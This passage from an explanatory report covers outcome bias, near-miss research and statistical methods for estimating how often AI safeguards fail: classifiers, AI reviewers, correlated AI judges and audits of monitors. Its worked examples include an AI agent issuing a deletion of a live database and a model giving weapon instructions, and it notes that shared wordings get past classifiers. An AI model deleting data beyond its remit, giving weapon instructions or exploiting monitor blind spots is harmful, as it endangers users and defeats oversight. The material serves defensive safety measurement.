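In a medical case, students might suspect that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, and 40 students rated the choices on a scale from 30 to −30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. The students rated his choice to gamble much higher if he won. They also rated his choice to take the $200 higher if they were told that the gamble would have lost.

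| Decision | Scale | Rating after the better news | Rating after the worse news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the bypass | 3 to −3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses the bypass | 3 to −3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man takes the gamble | 30 to −30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the $200 | 30 to −30 | 15.1 | 9.3 |

In another experiment, the outcome led students to put more trust in someone who had decided worse. The 111 participants imagined that a fellow student was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 for each if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. In two versions, the fellow student tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. The losing student therefore decided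 better than the winning one. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision. In their experiments, the students had all the relevant facts, so this reasoning didn't apply. Investigators rarely have all the facts, so some of the weight they give to outcomes may be justified.

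The first experiment was small, but the effect has held up in a larger one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version and so couldn't compare outcomes. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. For a patient's own decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The study used only one scenario. Every version also stated the outcome, so the results don't separate praise for good luck, which is the part that matters for events that end without harm, from blame for bad luck.

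People seem to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first group whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, though all seven had done so. Only 44 of the people in the later study thought that the outcome should be ignored, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

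The reviewer who approved the deletion of the live database made the same decision whether or not an engineer had moved the database an hour earlier. Because of outcome bias, managers are likely to excuse the approval if no data disappeared, but might discipline the same reviewer if it had. Baron and Hershey recommend reanalysing a decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. A company could do this by giving a second person the request and the information the reviewer had, without saying what happened next.

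### Near misses that look like successes

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) treats a near miss as a third outcome between success and failure, in which chance played a role in averting failure. Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. NASA staff were among those who did not clearly distinguish between the near miss and the success.

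Dillon and Tinsley then tested what people do after a near miss. Participants ran the daily operations of a Mars rover whose wheels could fail. In one experiment, two groups saw the same data on wheel failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose a riskier option.

Earlier escapes may be evidence that the danger is smaller than the data suggest, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many there were and how well people understood the danger beforehand. This could justify the choice, but Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation and concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A person can agree that the chance of losing the rover is unchanged and still worry about it less.

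*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) first examined decisions about flood insurance. People told of an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it, both among the general public and among people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, some chose no insurance at all. The second study gave participants varying probabilities of damage and asked whether they would evacuate before a hurricane. The near-miss effect remained strong even with the probability stated.

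The same two Georgetown researchers looked for the reason in a hurricane experiment published in 2016. Some participants heard nothing about earlier storms, some heard of a near miss that did no damage, and some heard of a near miss with vivid signs of harm. Those who heard of the harmless near miss were less likely to take precautions than either of the other groups. They were no more willing to take risks in general, but they felt more optimistic, which helped to explain their decisions. The researchers measured optimism but did not vary it separately, so the harmless story may also have affected decisions in other ways.

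### What "resilient" and "vulnerable" mean

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared two ways of interpreting near misses in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. They studied decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions. Seeing them as "disasters that almost happened" counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

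In *Close encounters*, Dillon classifies near misses, in which people had reason to expect a disaster and escaped it by chance, by how people interpret them. A near miss is resilient if the escape leads people to see the system as resilient, and vulnerable if it leads them to see the system as vulnerable. The same event can be either, as in Dillon's example of a house that a random pattern of trees saves from a mudslide. The near miss is resilient if the owner concludes that the house is safe from mudslides, and vulnerable if the owner concludes that the house would have been destroyed had the trees been a few metres further apart.

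In the research on near misses, chance prevents the harm in both "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Tinsley and colleagues limit their subject to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and set aside "last minute heroic efforts" in a footnote. But many readers would take "resilient" to mean that the safeguards held. *Interpreting near misses*, a column by the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman on the website of AIHA, an association of industrial hygienists, describes a resilient near miss as one where "you did a good job of preventing the accident" and a vulnerable one as one where "dumb luck" prevented it. Sandman correctly adds that these are ways of seeing a near miss more than kinds of near miss, but his explanations still give each a different cause.

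A resilient near miss is therefore not the same as a caught event. Most of the researchers' examples, such as the mudslide and the storm that turns away, are uncaught harmless events, however people see them. In one example that Newswise lists, a bomb fails to go off quickly enough, which gives people nearby time to disrupt the attack. This case is harder to classify, but it is an unplanned catch that luck made possible.

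The experiments show that people relax after a lucky escape, much as if a safeguard had worked. On Sandman's reading, they would instead show that people relax after their safeguards have worked, which could be sensible if the safeguards are good.

### How the wording of a report can reassure

Suppose the company writes up the deletion that hit nothing in one of two ways:

- An agent's delete command ran on the old server. No data affected.
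- A reviewer approved the deletion of a live database. The data survived because an engineer had moved it an hour earlier for unrelated reasons. The backup copy would probably have failed.

An accurate entry is likely to reassure readers if it describes a disaster that did not occur. Readers should be less inclined to relax if it describes one that almost happened. When an event ends without harm but no safeguard caught it, the entry itself should therefore state the harm it could have caused, so that a busy manager will see it.

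A frightening entry may mostly prevent false reassurance, rather than make readers more careful than they already were. Dillon says that people given vulnerable near-miss information are more likely to take precautions than people given the resilient kind. That leaves open whether they are more careful than people who heard about no near miss. In the 2016 experiment, the group that stood out from the other two was the one given the harmless story.

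The evidence on caught events is less direct, because the researchers' definition leaves out harm that a safeguard averted. Still, a label such as "safeguard worked" probably reassures readers at least as much as "no data affected", since it gives an apparent reason for the good ending. Some of that reassurance may be deserved. The careful reviewer deserves more trust than the distracted one, but the label fits a catch by either, so someone who reads only the label can't tell which kind of reviewer the company is relying on.

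### Real storms

These experiments mostly use vignettes, hypothetical scenarios in which participants read a few lines and decide what they would do, usually with nothing at stake. Participants may also have been told the odds, so an earlier escape adds little information. People facing a real storm don't know the exact odds, so an earlier escape can be evidence for them. They also have homes to protect, neighbours to copy and memories of past storms.

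Evidence from real storms is mixed. In July 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran followed later that year. Dillon describes a 1998 study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect among South Carolina residents and did not find one. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in residents' decisions about Fran.

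de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, while forecasts had the storm heading for them. Dorian never made landfall in Florida. When the researchers questioned 255 of the same people several months later, they were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat.

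This fits the near-miss effect, but we would expect people to worry less on an ordinary day than with a Category 5 hurricane approaching. To show that the escape had reassured them, the researchers would need to know how worried they were before Dorian formed, or how worry changed over the same months among similar people who were never threatened. Less worry also doesn't necessarily mean fewer precautions. The sample was older and better educated than the coastal population, and only 12 percent of those contacted took part in the first survey.

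Home buyers in Lee County, Florida, by contrast, seem to have taken a near miss as a warning. Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed the county in 1992. The economists Daniel Hallstrom and Kerry Smith found that after the storm, homes in the county's flood zones lost about 19 percent of their value relative to homes outside them.

The researchers' distinction can accommodate this result, because Andrew devastated communities on the other side of the state and made the potential harm vivid. But if a near miss counts as vulnerable whenever people become more careful afterwards, and as resilient whenever they don't, no result could contradict the theory. Researchers need to find out how people see a near miss before observing what they do. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* offers a partial solution, a questionnaire tested on 298 people that measures how prone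 someone is to see near misses as vulnerable or resilient.

### Organisations

Organisations have records, investigators and rules that a person reading a vignette lacks, but Tinsley writes that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, and that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow them. This kind of evidence is limited because investigators look for earlier near misses after a disaster and seldom count near misses that no disaster followed.

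The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is one such case. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis during launch and hit a booster rocket without harming the crew. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, and NASA launched the shuttle Endeavour the next month. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to accept foam strikes partly because earlier flights had survived them. One accident can't show how often such reasoning leads to disaster, but here experienced people with technical data and lives at stake drew much the same conclusion as the participants in the vignettes.

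BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study, co-written by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, of in-flight anomalies recorded on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed the significance of a project, and when they stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Madsen says that people naturally "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened", but that leaders can change this. The study is encouraging because it concerns real missions, though recognising a near miss is only the first step towards preventing an accident. Leaders may also stress safety most on projects where staff are already looking hard for problems, which could explain part of the link.

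Official statistics can also leave out near misses. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* notes that recording launches only as passed or failed can make a programme with several near misses look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure. Suppose one programme flies 50 times without a loss but has ten near misses, each with a one in ten chance of destroying the spacecraft. Another flies 50 times with no near misses and loses one spacecraft. Their recorded success rates are 100 percent and 98 percent. Yet the first programme's near misses would destroy one spacecraft on average, and it had only a 35 percent chance of losing none.

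It is also unclear how far findings about individuals apply to groups. Dillon asks which view would prevail if some decision-makers had experienced resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones, and calls for research on the question. During Columbia's last flight, some engineers were worried enough to seek images of the wing in orbit. Managers saw foam strikes as a maintenance problem and did not obtain the images.

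## Estimating how often a safeguard fails

Managers who know how often a barrier fails have less reason to judge it by how its last event ended. For a barrier that acts only after something else has gone wrong, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the share of demands on which it fails to act as intended. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, and contrasts it with a system that controls a dangerous process all the time, for which failures per hour make more sense. A refusal classifier and a command reviewer are closer to the shutdown system.

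### Counting failures and demands

Suppose a barrier faces n demands and fails on k of them. If every demand has the same chance p of defeating it, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k failures:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The observed count is most probable when p is k/n. The tank's high-level trip failed on two of twenty demands, which gives the 10 percent calculated earlier.

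This estimate is poor when k is zero. A barrier that has worked five times out of five gets a failure rate of zero, and so does one that has worked a thousand times out of a thousand. Bayesian statisticians avoid this by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about p before they see the data. One popular choice, the Jeffreys prior, has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the record. The average of the updated distribution, called the posterior mean, is

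(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

which is 8.3 percent after five successes and 0.05 percent after a thousand.

A company may also want an upper bound on the barrier's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound, which is close to 3/n once n is above about thirty. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is 0.3 percent. A barrier with a higher failure rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure.

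| Demands | Failures | k/n | Jeffreys mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The Jeffreys mean is a best guess that depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini use a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely at the start. After n successes, this prior gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial also succeeds. After 1,000 successes the chance of failure is 0.1 percent, twice the Jeffreys figure from the same record. The upper bound needs no prior, so it is the safer number to quote when a barrier has never failed.

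The formulas also apply to the refinery trip, which acted five times in five years although its designers expected it to act once in ten. If the designers had been right, the chance of five or more demands in five years would have been about one in 6,000, so the controls are almost certainly failing more often than they assumed. The five successes are very weak evidence about the trip itself. The designers chose one that should fail on 1 percent of demands, but five successes are compatible with a trip that fails on as many as 45 percent.

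Small samples leave the failure rate very uncertain, even when they contain failures. Anthropic's classifier missed 9 of 52 dangerous actions (17 percent), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

### Failures too rare to count

The precision of a measured failure rate depends mostly on how many failures the tester sees. With k failures, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so measuring a rate to within 10 percent takes about 100 failures. A barrier that fails once in 100,000 demands would therefore need about 10 million runs, the figure that *SCARCE* (2026) gives for AI systems.

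Few evaluations come close to that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) points out that "zero is not a rate" and mentions published tests that found no failures. In one, an OpenAI model did not fail in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, its true failure rate could still be about one in 930.

Their main example is a small language model that its developers trained further to write secure code. The model has to compare two secret tokens without the running time revealing anything about them, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Typically, neither the original nor the retrained model fails in 2,000 runs, so a tester can't tell whether the training helped. Measuring the two failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

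Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the change that the training made to the model's word-by-word probabilities, and keep going in that direction until the failure becomes common. They measure the rate there, which takes few samples, and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, which is accurate enough to distinguish one failure in 100,000 from one in 1,000. The method needs the full probabilities from the model before and after the training. A developer has these for its own models, but outsiders have them only for models whose weights are public. The method also assumes that the trend continues in roughly a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to rates that nobody has measured.

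Such methods estimate how often a model fails by chance on a given prompt, not how often users will send prompts that defeat it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also distinguishes this task from red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model fail. A red team that finds forty ways past a classifier has shown that it can fail, but not what share of real demands it fails on.

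### The missing denominator

All of these calculations need n, the number of demands, which a log of catches doesn't contain. A hundred logged blocks are just as consistent with a month of 100 demands and no misses as with a month of 200 demands and 100 misses.

If dangerous requests arrive at an average of λ a month and the classifier misses a share p of them, the average number of catches is

λ × (1 − p)

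The log can only be used to estimate the product λ(1 − p), where λ is the average number of dangerous requests per month and p is the probability that the classifier misses one. An average of 100 caught requests per month fits λ = 100 with p = 0, and also λ = 1,000 with p = 0.9. Keeping the log for longer makes the estimate of the product more precise but doesn't separate λ from p. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the monthly count rises from 100 to 150, there may be 50 percent more dangerous requests, or the classifier's catch rate may have improved from 60 to 90 percent.

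Voluntary reports have the same gap. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages for the US aviation regulator. Pilots who report a possible violation get limited immunity, so the number of reports depends partly on how much they fear a penalty. The system also excludes accidents, so it misses the failures that ended worst. Tamuz warns, as Kepner and Jones do for hospital reports, against treating changes in the number of reports as changes in safety.

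An organisation can get a denominator for the failure rate by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) compares this to the simulated emergencies that nuclear operators face when they requalify. In its illustration, an organisation finds 91.1 percent of errors with an automated checker and 50 percent without it, at the same false-alarm rate. An organisation that tested its reviewers only with the checker running would not know how much they relied on it.

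Another way is to examine a random sample of what the barrier let through. Suppose a classifier catches 100 dangerous replies in a month and passes a million others. Auditors read 10,000 of the million and find one dangerous reply. This gives an estimate of 100 misses, which would mean the classifier caught half of the dangerous replies. But finding one dangerous reply in the sample is compatible with about 3 to 560 misses, or a catch rate between 97 and 15 percent. Narrowing that range by random sampling would take far more reading, because nearly everything the auditors read is harmless.

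### Comparing two detectors

It is cheaper to run a second detector that searches for dangerous events in its own way, and to compare what the two find. Suppose a monitor catches 180 events in a month. A later audit, done without looking at the monitor's results, finds 100, of which 90 are also on the monitor's list. If the audit's finds are a fair sample of all the dangerous events, the monitor caught 90 percent of the sample and therefore about 90 percent of the total:

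total = (180 × 100) / 90 = 200

The monitor missed about 20 events. The audit found 10 of them, so an estimated 10 escaped both. The uncertainty from chance is modest, because the monitor's catching 90 of the audit's 100 events is compatible with a catch rate of about 82 to 95 percent, or a total of 189 to 218 events.

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), which checks official registers of rooftop solar panels against a separate detection method, places the idea in a long history of attempts to estimate populations from incomplete counts. It also uses the ecologists' rule that failing to find a species at a site doesn't show that it is absent.

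The estimate depends on the audit being as likely to find an event the monitor missed as one it caught. The audit found half of the monitor's 180 catches. If it found only a smaller share of the monitor's misses, its 10 extra finds represent many more than 20 events:

| Audit's chance of finding an event the monitor missed | Events the monitor missed | True total | Monitor's true catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
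| 50% | 20 | 200 | 90% |
| 25% | 40 | 220 | 82% |
| 10% | 100 | 280 | 64% |
| 5% | 200 | 380 | 47% |

The company would see the same three numbers, 180, 100 and 90, in every row. Detectors often share blind spots, because a request in an obscure language or a harmless-looking command can get past both.

This happens with programs that detect AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that different detectors made independent mistakes on human-written text, but that their misses on AI text overlapped, with a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark. A calculation that treats the detectors as independent therefore underestimates how much AI text there is. The overlap was larger between two detectors from the same company, Pangram 4 and an open model. Pangram 4 missed 4 percent of the AI texts that the open model caught, but 36 percent of those the open model missed.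 If the open model caught 80 of every 100 AI texts, an audit that used Pangram 4 to find AI texts would estimate that the open model caught 86 percent.

Auditors who start from the monitor's own alerts make the bias worse, because they will find what the monitor found. Auditors who search only the traffic the monitor passed have the opposite problem, because their list can't overlap with the monitor's. The best second detector uses a different method, such as interviewing affected users or searching server records. A company can also plant test events and check whether the audit does worse on those the monitor misses.

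### What one event shows about each barrier

An event counts as a success for the barrier that caught it and as a failure for each barrier it passed. It gives no evidence about later barriers, because they never had to act.

| Event | Classifier | Account check | Reviewer | Copy of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blocked answer | Success | No evidence | Not involved | Not involved |
| The refused command | Not involved | Not involved | Success | No evidence |
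| The unused answer | Failure | Failure | Not involved | Not involved |
| The deletion that hit nothing | Not involved | Not involved | Failure | No evidence |

The deletion that removed no data does not count as a success for the backup, because nobody needed the backup and it might not have worked.

This way of counting gives each barrier its own denominator. Suppose a company plants 1,000 dangerous requests. The classifier stops 940, the account check stops 36 of the remaining 60, and 24 get through. The classifier failed on 6 percent of its demands and the account check on 40 percent. A company that divided the 24 by all 1,000 requests would calculate a failure rate of 2.4 percent for the account check and conclude that it was the better barrier.

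The account check might fail on fewer than 40 percent of typical requests, because those that get past the classifier may be the best disguised. But 40 percent is the right number for calculating how often both barriers fail, since 0.06 × 0.40 is 2.4 percent, the rate observed. If the company had tested the account check on its own, with ordinary requests, and found a failure rate of 10 percent, it would have predicted that both barriers fail only 0.6 percent of the time.

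A company can recover some of the missing evidence by running the account check on the records of requests that the classifier blocked and seeing which ones the check would have flagged. This is harder with a human reviewer, who would have to treat the replayed command as real.

Nuclear engineers assess single events in a similar way, using a computer model of the whole plant. In precursor analysis, described in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021), analysts assign a probability of 1 to whatever happened and 0 to other triggering events, then calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged. Airline analysts who use ERC ask much the same question about the remaining barriers, but answer it by judgement.

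Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator fails one time in a hundred, and losing both would damage the core one time in five, the event carried a 0.2 percent chance of core damage. The estimate would be higher if whatever stopped the first generator, such as contaminated fuel, could also have stopped the other.

### When barriers fail together

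Suppose a classifier and an AI reviewer each miss 1 percent of dangerous commands. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01 percent, or one command in 10,000, but only if the failures are independent. Engineers often allow for common-cause failure with a beta factor, the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other one. If p is the failure rate of each barrier and f is the beta factor, the chance that both fail is approximately

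f × p + ((1 − f) × p)²

| Beta factor | Both barriers fail | One demand in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 5,050 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 925 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 199 |

A beta factor of 10 percent makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the barriers failed independently. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness still leaves about a 0.1 percent chance that all three fail, because the shared cause defeats all of them. In the generator example, the same beta factor raises the chance that the second generator fails from 1 to 10 percent, and the chance of core damage from 0.2 to 2 percent.

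Barriers can also fail together without any shared fault, because some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a separately written program is also more likely to fail on it. Suppose that one command in ten is deceptive and that each barrier misses 10 percent of the deceptive commands and none of the others. Each barrier then misses 1 percent of all commands. Even if the two barriers fail independently on any given command, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of all commands, which is ten times the 0.01 percent obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

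Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several kinds of check on 560 AI agent actions that should have been blocked. One set of fixed rules missed 13.4 percent of them and one AI judge missed 10.5 percent. Together they missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent would have missed 1.1 percent together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2 percent. When one judge was wrong, the other was wrong about half the time. The actions were written examples that nobody was adapting to get past the checks, so the misses of the rules and the judge may not stay nearly independent against a determined attacker.

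AI systems that write programs also make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a classic experiment that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial joint failure. Using a second model to check the first is therefore likely to add less protection than the second model's test score suggests.

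*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that using several layers of AI safety techniques is better than searching for one extremely dependable technique, since no single technique is dependable enough. How much better depends on whether the techniques share failure modes.

Measuring the beta factor is difficult because joint failures are rare. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) combines counts of how many components each failure involved with a prior that is given the same weight as a chosen number of observed failures. If the prior has the weight of twenty failures and the company has had four, the result will mostly reflect the analysts' prior beliefs. They should therefore test whether their conclusion changes with a different prior.

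### Whether a harmless event is good news

A barrier's failure rate is only part of the risk. A company also needs to know how often dangerous events happen and how often they cause harm. An event that ends without harm is evidence about both. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, uses two scenarios to explain why safety professionals and employees can draw opposite conclusions from such an event.

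If people know that there is usually one accident for every ten near misses, they can expect more accidents when near misses increase. If nobody knows the ratio, each near miss that ends well is evidence that the behaviour rarely leads to an accident. Sandman considers both conclusions rational. A safety manager who warns employees about a near miss is reasoning from a known ratio, but the employees may conclude from the same event that the danger is small.

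Writing the scenarios as a model shows where one gives way to the other. Let dangerous events arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and let h be the chance that such an event does harm. The accident rate is λ × h. Suppose that knowledge about λ follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, roughly as if someone had already seen a events in b years. Knowledge about h follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, roughly as if someone had seen α harmful events and β harmless ones. After T more years with m events, all harmless, the expected accident rate is

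(a + m)/(b + T) × α/(α + β + m)

If there had been no events, it would be

a/(b + T) × α/(α + β)

Compared with an equally long quiet period, the harmless events therefore raise the expected accident rate when a is less than α + β, however many events there were. So a harmless event is bad news if people know less about how often such events happen than about how often they do harm.

The risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh found in 1990 that a precursor can raise or lower the estimated accident rate, depending on what people knew beforehand. In the invented figures below, both companies put the chance of harm at 10 percent, and after a quiet year both expect two accidents per century.

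| What the company knows best | a | α + β | Accidents per century after a quiet year | After one harmless event | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of harm | 2 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| The frequency of events | 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The deletion that hit nothing belongs in the first row. The company can test how often the copy of its data works, and it knows that the engineer's move was a coincidence, so it has a good idea of how much harm such a deletion usually does. It learned from this event that its agents and reviewers produce dangerous deletions more often than it thought.

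The unused answer is less clear, because nobody knows precisely how many people who obtain weapon instructions act on them. If the developer knew that a hundred such answers had come to nothing, that would be somewhat reassuring. But if the developer doesn't know what happened, the event adds one to a and nothing to α + β, so it always raises the expected accident rate. Recording the event as harmless can lower the expected rate instead.

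Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, applies the reasoning about the unknown ratio to a series of narrow escapes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in a high-risk year is either 50 percent or 5 percent. Twenty such years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the chance is 5 percent, so someone who began almost certain that it was 50 percent should change their mind. Grilo's calculation concerns the chance of catastrophe once a year is already high-risk. Twenty such years may also show that high-risk years are more frequent than anyone thought, and the model above weighs that against the lower chance of harm.

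The same reasoning makes near misses useful for estimating how often rare accidents happen. Bier and Yi write in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (1995) that data on precursors can help produce accurate estimates when accident data are sparse. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrates one such method on the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. Suppose a plant has had no accidents in five years. By the 3/n rule, its accident rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year. If it has also had 40 precursors, each with a 1 percent chance that the remaining barriers would have failed, the estimate is 0.08 a year. But the 1 percent usually comes from multiplying several barriers' failure rates, so the estimate can easily be ten times too low if the barriers share a weakness.

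### What breaks the model for AI systems

Even a perfect test record under ideal conditions provides only limited evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knew nothing about a program's reliability before seeing it run for some time without failing. For this observer, the program has an even chance of running at least as long again before its first failure. A typical target for critical aircraft systems is a billion hours without failure, and the observer would need to see a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect a billion more. Similarly, a classifier that has stopped 1,000 dangerous requests in a row has about an even chance of missing at least one of the next 1,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing,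 while another part describes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

These results depend on the tests resembling real use, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If a company knows how its tests differ from real demands, it can correct for the difference by reweighting the results. Suppose half of its planted requests are in English, of which the classifier misses 1 percent, and half are in other languages, of which it misses 20 percent. The overall miss rate in the tests is 10.5 percent. If 90 percent of real dangerous requests are in English, the miss rate in use is 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2.9 percent. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of requests that the tests left out.

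Tests also leave out failures that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will produce a new type of failure. I. J. Good and Alan Turing's classic estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions reveal twelve types of failure, five of which appeared exactly once, the chance of a new type in the next session is about 0.5 percent.

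A developer who checks this figure after every session and releases the system as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when the figure is low by chance. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. In tests on records of real coding-agent sessions, the bound was also tighter than simpler ones. It assumes that users' tasks come from a fixed distribution, although an extension allows the test tasks to come from a different one.

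Littlewood and Strigini show that the last few faults take a long time to find because they rarely cause errors. Engineers find and remove the more common faults early. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

AI developers also replace their models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without failures caused by the repair. A new model is a much bigger change than a repair. One crude response is to give old evidence less weight. If a classifier stopped 1,000 planted requests on the previous model, and the company counts each as a tenth of a new test, the old record adds 100 demands. With 200 new demands and still no failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent,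 instead of the 0.25 percent from counting all 1,200 in full. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, and reviewers should be able to see it.

A safeguard's failure rate is hardest to estimate when it faces adversaries, because they choose their attempts to defeat it. A classifier that misses 1 percent of dangerous requests has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of 100 independent attempts, and a person who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner. Once someone finds a wording that works every time and shares it, last month's failure rate no longer applies. If 5 percent of next month's dangerous requests use that wording, the rate rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

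These problems matter because developers are beginning to rely on such rates in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could use tests of its safeguards to estimate expected harm and compare the estimate with a threshold set in advance. Some risk always remains. In industries that already use safety cases, a named risk owner must decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes.

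Suppose that 200 people a year try to get weapon instructions from a chatbot, 5 percent of them succeed, and one in a thousand of those who succeed would use the instructions. The expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year. If the risk owner's limit is 0.05 a year, the chatbot passes. If people share a wording that raises the success rate to 50 percent, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year and the chatbot fails, even though every test in the safety case was accurate when the developer ran it.

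## What AI incident definitions and laws record

Estimating how often a safeguard fails requires records of both the events it stopped and the events it missed. Official definitions of an AI incident influence what companies record and what they disclose. By late 2026, laws, voluntary guidance and public databases contained several such definitions. Each can be tested on the four cases by asking whether the event would be recorded and whether the record would include what prevented the harm.

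### The OECD's incidents and hazards

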